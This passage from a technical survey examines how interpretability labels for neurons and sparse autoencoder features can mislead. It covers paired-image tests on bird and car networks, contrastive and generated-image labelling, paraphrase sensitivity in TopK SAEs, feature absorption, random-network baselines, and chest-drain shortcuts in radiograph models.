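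The researchers alter only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation in the image, and always at least four. The patches then pass through the last layer of the network, and a separately trained decoder turns them back into an image. For one bird feature, the top images suggested pale tail feathers but were also consistent with a tail pose, a prominent tail or flight. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail in the decoded image became bright white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

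### Choosing between two similar birds

To find out whether redrawn images help in general, the researchers ran a paired-image test with two networks on each of four datasets (NABirds and CUB, which contain birds, a car dataset, and ImageNet), giving eight settings. For each setting, they chose 1,000 features at random from those that passed several filters, and five pairs of new photographs per feature. The network's representations of the two photographs in a pair were more alike than those of 99% of random pairs, but one photograph activated the feature less than 15% as much as the other. GPT-5.6-Terra saw some evidence about the feature and had to choose which photograph activated it more, so chance is again 50%.

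Because the pairs are matched, a judge gets less help from overall resemblance than people did in the earlier paired-image tests. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label written from the top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and redrawn images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
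| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The low-activation images helped most. Averaged over all eight settings, adding them to the top images raised accuracy by 5.0 points, while adding redrawn images raised it by only 0.8. Redrawn images added another 1.0 point when the judge already had both top and low-activation images. Low-activation images also take almost no extra work to collect, since the pass over the dataset that finds the top images finds them too. Redrawing requires a decoder that works with the particular network.

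Gains of about a point could be partly luck, and the researchers report no error bars. With 5,000 pairs, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and probably more because the five pairs for each feature are not independent. Accuracy also depends on which features are tested. Two smaller tests on 200 NABirds features, with apparently the same evidence, gave 70.6% and 63.4%. Still, adding redrawn images to the other two kinds improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings. If the redrawn images had no effect and the settings were independent, at least seven would improve about 3.5% of the time.

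The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where redrawn images lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when added to both other kinds and by 3.3 points when added to the top images alone. They raised accuracy slightly with SigLIP 2. The researchers point out that ImageNet's categories are coarser, so the right photograph is easier to identify without help. This would explain why the gain was small with SigLIP 2, but not why accuracy fell with DINOv3. The DINOv3 SAE for ImageNet also had a larger reconstruction error than those for birds and cars, so its directions may be less clean and the redrawn images more misleading.

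These results come from a judge that looked at images, but a database of labels stores only text. In one of the smaller tests, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence label from each combination of evidence, then used only that label to choose between the photographs. Labels written from the top images gave an accuracy of 62.9%. Adding low-activation images raised this to 67.3%, but also adding redrawn images left it at 67.1%. When the judge saw all three kinds of image directly, its accuracy was 72.9%. The labels therefore left out the extra information in the redrawn images, perhaps because one sentence was too short to hold it.

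The filters limit how far the results apply. The researchers removed features that were active too often or hardly ever, had fewer than five suitable pairs, or had more than 20% of their activation in the background. The last group includes some of the features that top images are most likely to misrepresent, such as one that responds to the sky behind a flying bird. People might also interpret the redrawn images differently from GPT-5.6-Terra, which made all the choices.

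A more basic problem is that redrawing an image often fails to change the feature's activation as intended. When the researchers passed the redrawn images back through the network and its SAE, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, compared with at most about 50% by chance. A judge who took the other 35.6% at face value would draw the wrong conclusion about what activates the feature.

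Interventions were more reliable for features of the whole image. DINOv3 produces a separate summary of each image, but the decoder can't turn this summary into a picture. So the researchers found the patch features that most affected a given summary feature and moved the patches along a weighted combination of those features' directions. This changed the summary feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. For one car feature, the headlights became taller and brighter.

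They compared this with moving the patches along the gradient, the change that should raise the summary feature fastest. At one strength, the gradient raised the feature by 342.5 inside the network, while a combination of 256 patch features raised it by 99.8. But the gradient also ruined the image. When they measured the feature again from the redrawn images, the gradient had lowered it by 18.5 and the combination had raised it by 33.9. A change can therefore have a large effect inside the network without changing the picture in a meaningful way.

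### Similar images that leave the unit inactive

The low-activation images in the bird test didn't have to resemble the top images. A perched sparrow differs from a flying gull in many ways, so its low activation rules out few explanations of the feature. Low activation on a gull in the same pose but with a dark tail would rule out many more.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find this kind of image. The method represents every image with CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings. For each top image, it then finds the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than the unit's average. One SAE feature in the study had a spider in almost all its top images, and other labelling methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The similar images with low activations showed spiders and insects without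 webs. The new method produced the label "spider web", and one of the feature's top five images shows a web with no spider.

The method removes from each top image whatever it shares with its low-activation partner. If p is the embedding of the top image and n the embedding of its partner, both with length 1, the adjusted embedding is

v = p − λ (p · n) n

where λ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first number in an embedding stands for webs and the second for spiders. A top image showing both might be p = (0.6, 0.8), and a partner showing only a spider would be n = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" scores 0.6. With λ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), so "web" still scores 0.6 and "spider" scores zero. The researchers combine the adjusted embeddings from 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and choose the label whose text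 embedding matches best.

They also showed both sets of images to a language model that can read images and asked it what was present in the top images but missing from their partners. The labels became less repetitive. Of 600 labels for 200 SAE features, an average of 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images.

To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each one and divided the unit's average activation on them by its highest activation on any real image in the probing dataset. For 200 units in ResNet-50, this ratio averaged 34% with the subtraction and 28% with SemanticLens, which the subtraction extends. For one type of SAE, the averages were 57% and 50%. But on real images, the label's estimated correlation with the unit's activations was highest for Linear Explanations, at 0.28 compared with 0.24. The subtraction therefore seems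 better at identifying what strongly activates a unit than at describing its whole range of activations.

Subtraction can also remove part of the correct concept. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and the partners of its top images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting what they shared removed much of the "animal" part of the embedding, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With λ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

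This happened more often with photographs of skin lesions, which look much alike. The average similarity between top images and their partners was 0.96, where 1 means identical. For a pair this similar, full subtraction leaves a vector 28% as long as the original. Labels chosen this way from the eight diagnostic categories had an average correlation of 0.12 with the features' activations, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens. With λ = 0.5 and labels suggested by a language model that had seen both sets of images, the correlation rose to 0.25, the highest in that experiment. For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The partner images were the same kind of close-up, and full subtraction gave "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

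Contrast can separate two properties only if the dataset contains images that show one without the other. The spider images were useful because some spiders appeared without webs. If every spider in the dataset sat on a web, the most similar image with a low activation would probably show neither, and the subtraction would leave both "spider" and "web". The same limit applies to medical images when a disease almost always appears with its treatment.

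### Generating images from the label

A text-to-image model can supply combinations that the dataset lacks. The test runs in the opposite direction from labelling: the researcher generates images from the label and checks whether they activate the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a version with 40 images per label, each generated from the prompt "photograph of a" followed by the label. If a(k) is the unit's average activation on images for label k, the label's score is

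score(k) = (a(k) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest averages for any label on the list. The best label on the list always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, however well or badly they describe the unit.

Labels that SemanticLens chose from ImageNet's class names averaged 0.75 for units in the last layer of a ResNet-50, compared with 0.06 for random labels. In the first of the four layers tested, SemanticLens's labels averaged 0.58 and random labels 0.48. The researchers think the available labels suited these early units poorly, so no label produced a much higher activation than the others. A score of 0.5 is therefore close to the random average in the first layer tested but far above it in the last.

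*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to search for labels as well as test them. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another label, usually for ten rounds. For one unit in a network trained to recognise scenes, the starting candidates included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

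Ten rounds of search found labels whose generated images activate the units more strongly, as the search was designed to do, but these labels were hardly better at predicting how the units respond to ordinary photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues used AUC to measure how well a unit's activation separates ordinary photographs from images generated from its label. Over 100 units in each of six networks, the average AUC rose from 0.90 for the best starting label to 0.95 for the final label. The average correlation with activations on real photographs barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047.

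Part of the gain also came from using the same image generator for the search and the test. When the search used a different generator, the AUC fell to 0.93, still above the best competing method's 0.84, and the correlation stayed about the same.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also applied the search to units that a classifier associates with an ImageNet class because of something that appears with it. Their examples include the five strongest such units for the class "Bathing Cap". Generated images can help here because they don't have to contain the class itself. On average, LINE's images activated these units more than those of DEXTER, another method that optimises text prompts, but often less than those of DiffExplainer, whose images tend to contain visual artefacts. The search did less well on a feature related to graduation attire. The researchers attribute this partly to starting from ImageNet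 class names unrelated to the feature.

Image generators learn from photographs, so they can reintroduce the confound. Suppose a unit outputs 10 when an image contains a spider web and 0 otherwise, but its label is "spider". If the generator draws a web in 70% of its spider pictures, the unit's average activation on them is 7. If "spider web" isn't on the list and no other label does better, "spider" gets a perfect SemanticLens score of 1. The AUC test would not reveal the mistake either. If 1% of ordinary photographs contain a web, the label gets an AUC of about 0.85. The "weightlifting" label could be wrong in a similar way, because pictures of weightlifting usually include a gym, and the unit might respond to gym floors or mirrors.

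This doesn't always happen. For the SAE feature that Bouanani and colleagues labelled "spider web", images generated from "spider" did not activate it strongly, so the test separated spiders from webs. But a high score for "spider" would have been ambiguous unless someone had checked the images for webs.

A more careful test is to generate images of the suspected confound without the named object. In the SemanticLens experiments, an ImageNet classifier's output for "Ox" seemed to depend partly on units for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the dataset. The researchers generated images of these without an ox. The "Ox" output separated real ox photographs from images of any one of the three with an AUC above 0.98. When all three appeared together, the AUC dropped to 0.91, and "Ox" was among the classifier's top five predictions for more than half of the images.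 Testing only one confound at a time would have understated the problem. The generated images still need checking, because a generator prompted for a cart might add an ox to pull it.

Editing a real photograph keeps more of the original scene. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove only the object named in a unit's label. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activations of the corresponding units to almost zero, which is good evidence that these units were not responding to the surrounding landscape. For other units, the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which may lower the activation by itself, so Zaigrajew and colleagues advise inspecting the edited images by hand.

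## Language-model features that look clear but miss paraphrases

Many of the wrong labels described so far belong to polysemantic neurons. Researchers hoped that top examples would be more trustworthy for SAE features, because a unit with a single meaning should show that meaning in any sample of the inputs that activate it. Early results partly supported this. Huben and colleagues found that labels for SAE features had higher simulation scores than labels for the comparison units. When they used only random text fragments, the scores fell significantly, but the labels for SAE features still scored higher.

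Even a feature with only one meaning may be inactive on some texts with that meaning, and its top examples can't show which texts it misses. A feature's sensitivity is the share of suitable texts that activate it. This is close to the precision of a label, except that example texts, rather than a label, define which texts are suitable.

### Competing for a limited number of places

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested whether features stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. It studied TopK SAEs, which limit how many features can be active at once. A TopK SAE scores every feature for the input, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among those k.

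Suppose k is 3. The original text is "The surgeon postponed the operation" and the paraphrase is "The surgeon put off the operation".

| Feature | Score on original | Activation | Score on paraphrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| People at work | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Delays | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The score for "delays" falls by only 0.2, but this moves it from third place to fourth, so its activation drops from 2.1 to zero. The paraphrase is still about a delay, and the score shows that the SAE still detects one.

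A feature's margin, m, is its score minus the kth-highest score among the other features, with k = 3 in this example. If a paraphrase changes the margin by η, the feature falls out of the top k when m + η < 0. For "delays", m is 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 and η is −0.2, so it falls out. "Surgery" has a margin of 4.0 and would stay in the top three after a much larger drop.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers had GPT-4o write paraphrases and checked by hand that each kept the original meaning. They ran both versions through GPT-2 small, averaged the layer-8 activations over all the tokens in each text, and passed the averages through the SAE. Sensitivity is the share of features active on the original that are also active on the paraphrase. These are the results for 148 pairs of texts:

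| How often the feature is active | 3,072 features, k = 32 | 12,288 features, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (0.5% to 5% of tokens) | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| Medium (5% to 50%) | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Common (50% or more) | 0.998 | 0.956 |

Rare features failed most often. The researchers say the loss in the larger SAE was concentrated in rare features, but medium features lost just as much. The "rare" group also excludes features active on less than 0.5% of tokens. These make up about 8,760 of the 11,892 features in the larger SAE that were ever active, and the study doesn't report their sensitivity.

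The larger SAE has both more features and a higher k, so the researchers trained SAEs with nine combinations of the two. The average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. The number of features made little difference.

A fourth place would have kept "delays" active in the example, but extra places go to features with lower scores, which tend to be closer together. The share of texts where the last selected score and the first rejected score were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% at k = 32 to 54% at k = 128. A higher k also means that more weak activations count as active to begin with, which could lower the average even if no individual feature became less stable. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction alone would favour the less stable SAEs.

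A feature's margin above the cutoff predicted whether it would drop out. In the SAE with k = 128, 94.1% of the eighth of cases closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it. The first figure is probably too high. The number of cases matches 128 selected features for each of 295 pairs, so it seems to include features with negative scores, which were never active.

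The researchers also checked an SAE for Gemma 2 9B in which each feature has its own threshold and doesn't compete with other features to be active. Among features active on the original text, the 10% closest to their thresholds became inactive on the paraphrase 61.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the 10% farthest from them. The problem therefore also occurs outside TopK SAEs. Top examples are the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they usually come from the range where paraphrasing is least likely to make it inactive.

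### A repair, and what it costs

To make features more stable, the researchers added a penalty to the SAE's training. For each feature active on an original text, they compared its score on the paraphrase with a kind of average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty applied unless the feature's score was at least 0.01 above that average.

They chose the settings on the 148 pairs and then tested the repair on 1,712 new ones. It raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). Without the repair, the same SAEs had scored 0.585 on the first set of pairs. Changing the texts therefore made a bigger difference than switching from the smaller SAE to the larger one.

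A simpler penalty, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, worked badly. It halved the share of near-ties, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced the sensitivity of rare features to 0.428 on the first set.

Part of the repair's benefit may come from making features active more often in general. In a separate check, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The repair therefore did little to make the features more selective for the correct paraphrase.

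The 0.452 is surprisingly high for features that are active on at most 5% of tokens, perhaps because of the averaging. The SAE was trained on single tokens, and an average over a whole text may activate much the same features whatever the text is about. Averaging can also dilute a feature that responds to one word. The sensitivity figures may therefore be quite different for SAEs used in the normal way, one token at a time.

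The repair also helped less in other models. Rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 0.647 to 0.639 in Gemma 2 9B.

### New texts that resemble the top examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran an earlier test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using new texts on the same theme instead of paraphrases. For each feature, they collected ten top examples and five others, each about 21 tokens long. They gave all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. For a watermelon feature, the new texts included a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition.

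The researchers didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature. If a feature is inactive on a text written from its label, either the label is wrong or the feature misses some suitable texts, and the test can't show which. In early trials, adding an automated label also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Most features had high sensitivity. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. But of 1,347 features with excellent labels (automated scores of at least 0.9), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

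Ten texts give only a rough measurement of a feature's sensitivity. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance, assuming the ten results are independent. Almost none would score 0.2 or less, so the 23 features that did are much stronger evidence that some features miss suitable texts.

The new texts might also have failed because they didn't resemble the examples. To check this, annotators compared 62 of the failed texts with the feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". When they compared other real examples in the same way, they rated 83% "indistinguishable". One of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the annotators did not know where each text came from, which reduces the risk of bias.

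Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and usually remained active when the surrounding text was cut short. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, so the averages may not hold for rare features or those that need a long context.

The two studies reached different results on what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features and higher in SAEs that allow more features to be active at once (a higher k). Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that the number of features had little effect in GPT-2, and that sensitivity clearly fell as k rose. Part of the difference may come from the examples, because Tian and colleagues started mostly from strong activations, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues counted every activation, including the weak ones that a higher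 k lets in. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Feature absorption

Some gaps in a feature's coverage have a systematic cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a second feature that responded to variants of "short" was active.

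The researchers call this feature absorption, and it results from how SAEs are trained. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the SAE must reconstruct s + t. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, a total of 2. If the second feature's direction is (s + t)/√2 instead, a single activation of √2 (about 1.41) reconstructs the same vector. Training penalises the total activation, so it favours the second solution, in which the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

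Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another present in 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature stopped activating when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

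They also tested whether the "short" feature carried the spelling information in Gemma. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", far more than setting any other feature to zero. After they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measured it only for first letters, where the correct answer is always known, so their results don't show how common absorption is for concepts such as deception. They think their count is too low because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, reports that the general feature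 often remains weakly active.

An accurate label for the Gemma feature would be something like "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words". Nobody could write that label from the top examples, because the exceptions never appear among them.

### Good scores for features of untrained networks

A feature can match its label well and still reveal nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to and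 from vectors.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and to score the labels, mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Labels for the control scored close to chance, so the test can detect features with no consistent meaning.

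The random networks probably do well because they still receive the same vector each time a word such as "cat" appears. Random weights turn this vector into a different one that an SAE can detect, and the label "the word 'cat'" is then correct and easy to test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of the trained models covered more tokens, as you would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

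According to a reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but thought the labelling method partly explained them. Model size also affects the results. Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show what SAEs learn from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

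A high score is therefore evidence that the label predicts the feature's activations on the tested texts. It isn't evidence that the feature comes from training, just as a clear theme wasn't evidence that BERT used a random direction. It also doesn't show that the feature is active on every text the label fits, since some features with scores above 0.9 missed most of the new texts. Comparing the scores with those from a randomised copy of the model would help show whether the feature comes from training, but not whether it misses texts that fit its label.

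### Labels based on a feature's effects

A label written from top examples describes what activates a feature, but researchers often want to know what the feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of labelling features by their effects. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token:

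w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. High numbers mark tokens the feature promotes, and low numbers those it suppresses. The second method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then writes a label from the tokens found by either method.

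The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they raised the feature's activation while the model wrote text, then did the same with two other features. A judge picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

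Labels from top examples generally did better on the input test, and labels from effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all the evidence usually gave the best results on both. But the input test is lenient. A feature that is active on one of the five matching sentences and inactive on the other nine sentences would pass, despite missing 80% of the sentences that fit its label.

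Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the labels from top examples and from VocabProj by hand for 100 features whose labels had both passed their tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

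One feature in the study was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war, which suggests that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the top examples might call it a business feature and be surprised by the effect of amplifying it.

A feature's effects on the model's output can also provide a label when the feature has no top examples. The researchers took 1,850 features that were never active in a public database's sample of text and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the main stream of activations running through the model, and 9% of those in its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token, which is very unlike ordinary text, so the features may still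 play little role in normal use.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that refines both kinds of label. It can test every token in the vocabulary by placing it in a short phrase, change the feature's activation and inspect the effects, and revise its labels for up to ten rounds. It also writes a third description, which explains how the input and output are connected. In the paper's example, a feature is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely".

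On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent's input labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. This score combines how often texts that match the label activate the feature with how often closely related texts that don't match leave it inactive. On a separate test of output labels, the agent scored 66.7% and TokenChange 27.8%. But the agent has an advantage over TokenChange because it uses its scores as feedback while revising its labels, and it needs about 157 times as many tokens per feature as TokenChange. A second language model made the same pass-or-fail decision on output labels 87% of the time.

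Liu and colleagues found that the input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the features with reliable labels for both. In the comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 59% of the label pairs fell into categories other than "similar." The two studies used different categories, and both left out features that were hard to label, so neither figure estimates the rate for SAE features in general.

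## Chest radiographs: labels taken from the reports of the top images

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on a radiograph (an X-ray image). A feature that detects the tube can therefore appear to detect the disease.

In an invented dataset of 10,000 radiographs, 500 show a collapsed lung, and 400 of those also show a drain. Another 100 show a drain but no collapsed lung. One feature is active on every image with a drain and on no others:

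| Group | Images | Images that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a drain | 400 | 400 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 100 | 0 |
| Drain without a collapsed lung | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 9,400 | 0 |

About 80% of the feature's top images show a collapsed lung, so someone would probably label it "collapsed lung". This label has 80% recall, 80% precision and a correlation of 0.79 with the feature's activations, whereas labels from the best method for ImageNet neurons had an average correlation of only 0.21. But the feature misses all 100 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

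Some common tests would also miss the error. The feature is active on 80% of images that show a collapsed lung and 1% of other images, which seems to confirm the label. In a detection test with 50 active and 50 random inactive images, a judge who applied the label perfectly would classify about 90% of the images correctly. There is a 59% chance that none of the inactive images would show an untreated collapsed lung.

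A researcher has to hold one property fixed and vary the other to expose the error. Among images of collapsed lungs, the feature is active on all those with a drain and none without. It is also active on images with a drain whether or not the lung has collapsed. If it responded to both the drain and the collapse, its activation would differ in each comparison.

### Finding out which images show a drain

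These comparisons require drain labels, which two large public collections of chest radiographs don't include. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that the labels are missing from CheXpert, and *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports the same for NIH ChestX-ray14. Both studies used a second network to find the drains. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* found every drain in its test set and had an accuracy of 97.1%, so all its errors there were false alarms.

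Even a low rate of false alarms can matter. Suppose a detector finds every drain in the invented dataset but also reports one in 3% of the images without a drain. It would wrongly add 282 images to the group with a drain and no collapsed lung. The feature would then appear to be active on only 26% of that group, compared with 99% of collapsed lungs with a drain, so it would seem to need a collapsed lung to activate. Comparing collapsed lungs with and without a drain would still show that the feature depends on the drain, because it would be active on none of the 97 images left in the group without one. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* reduced the risk of such mistakes by keeping only images that its detector classified with high confidence.

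### Portable machines, side markers and race

Classifiers do use cues like the drain. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a 2018 blog post, John Zech examined heatmaps from a network trained to diagnose chest conditions. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart raised the network's prediction, but so did the word "PORTABLE" on the image and the letter L that marks the patient's left side. Technicians bring portable machines to patients too ill to leave their beds, so the label is evidence of disease. For another patient, the side marker of a regular scanner lowered the prediction.

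Pneumonia is harder to see, and the network seemed to rely more on these cues. It gave one patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, high for a dataset where the average was 1.2%. The lower edges of the image contributed most to this prediction, while two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung lowered the predicted probability. Zech and his collaborators also trained a network on images from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. It learned to identify the hospital system and used this in its predictions, which improved its performance on the pooled data but not at a new hospital.

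Testing on another dataset doesn't expose every such cue. Zech points out that the link between portable scans and disease probably holds at most hospitals, because doctors everywhere order these scans for very ill patients. Relabelling on a second dataset exposed the unstable labels in BERT, but a "pneumonia" feature that really detects portable scans could keep its wrong label on another hospital's scans.

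*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) provides more recent evidence for drains and markers. It attached small classifiers to successive parts of MedCLIP, a model that connects medical images with text. On NIH images, the classifiers' average confidence in a pneumothorax eventually reached 0.35 to 0.41 for patients who had one and stayed below 0.25 for those who didn't. Among the patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when the image showed a drain. In a second dataset, PadChest, the images with drains also had an "R" marker in the corner, so comparing images with and without drains could not separate the effect of the drain from that of the marker. Only four of the PadChest images with a drain showed a pneumothorax.

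Some cues aren't visible to people. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs, which doctors can't do by looking at the images. If a feature's activation depended on race, a person could study its top images closely and still not see what they shared. Comparing its activations across racial groups could reveal the pattern, but only if the dataset recorded race.

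### Labels written without looking at the images

Someone looking at a feature's top radiographs could notice the drain, but *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to label features from the radiologists' written reports. Its system, SAE-Rad, applies an SAE with 49,152 features to Rad-DINO, an image network trained on chest radiographs. About 14 features are active on a typical image. For each feature, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reports for the ten top images and asked it what the feature detected. To describe a new radiograph, SAE-Rad collects the labels of the active features, and Claude combines them into a report.

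Claude was prompted to make the label as specific as possible and to join its parts with "and" instead of "or". In the paper's example, eight of the ten reports mention an enlarged heart (Claude counted seven), five of those also mention an abnormal aorta, and two reports mention neither. Claude's label was an enlarged heart together with aortic abnormalities, which fits only five reports, while "enlarged heart" alone would have fitted eight.

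Enlarged hearts and twisted, calcified aortas are both more common in older people, so the feature might instead respond to general signs of ageing. Claude would have had little chance of discovering this, because patients' ages are removed from the reports in the dataset, MIMIC-CXR.

Abdulaal and colleagues show the top images for several features. Many of these features correspond to devices, including deep brain stimulators, orthopaedic rods and screws, and neck catheters in patients who also have wires from heart surgery. Others correspond to bowel obstruction, body piercings and images with inverted brightness. Inversion is a property of the file and is unrelated to the patient's health, so a radiologist would have little reason to mention it. A labeller reading ten reports might therefore find no clue to what the images shared.

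Another feature corresponds to "female radiographs with no pathology detected". This description combines a patient's sex with a medical finding, and the top images alone can't show which one the feature responds to. It might respond to the outline of the breasts, to clear lungs or to the combination. As with drains, a researcher would test this by comparing radiographs of healthy women with those of healthy men and those of women with a lung disease.

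The difference matters because SAE-Rad uses labels as evidence when it writes reports. If the feature responds to breast outlines but a labeller reads ten normal reports, the label will probably be something like "normal chest radiograph". When the feature is active on a radiograph of a woman with pneumonia, that label would wrongly suggest that her lungs are clear. SAE-Rad does use labels that report normal findings. The example in its prompt for writing reports is a feature for "the absence of pneumothorax", with the highest possible importance score.

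### What reports leave out

A report can omit something plainly visible in the image. In one of the paper's examples, SAE-Rad described a dialysis catheter that the radiologist's report had left out. Abdulaal and colleagues note that the detail in a report probably depends on the reason for the scan, the patient's history, the urgency of the request and where the patient is receiving care. They raise this as a problem for scoring generated reports, because a correct statement counts as an error if the original report doesn't mention it. The omissions can also mislead the labeller, because the feature labels are taken from these reports.

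Suppose radiologists mention every collapsed lung in the invented dataset but only 60% of the drains. Of the reports for the drain feature's top ten images, about eight would mention a collapsed lung and about six would mention a drain. A labeller would choose "collapsed lung", even though all ten images show a drain. This would tend to happen whenever radiologists mentioned fewer than 80% of the drains. Reading more reports wouldn't help, because they would leave out drains at the same rate.

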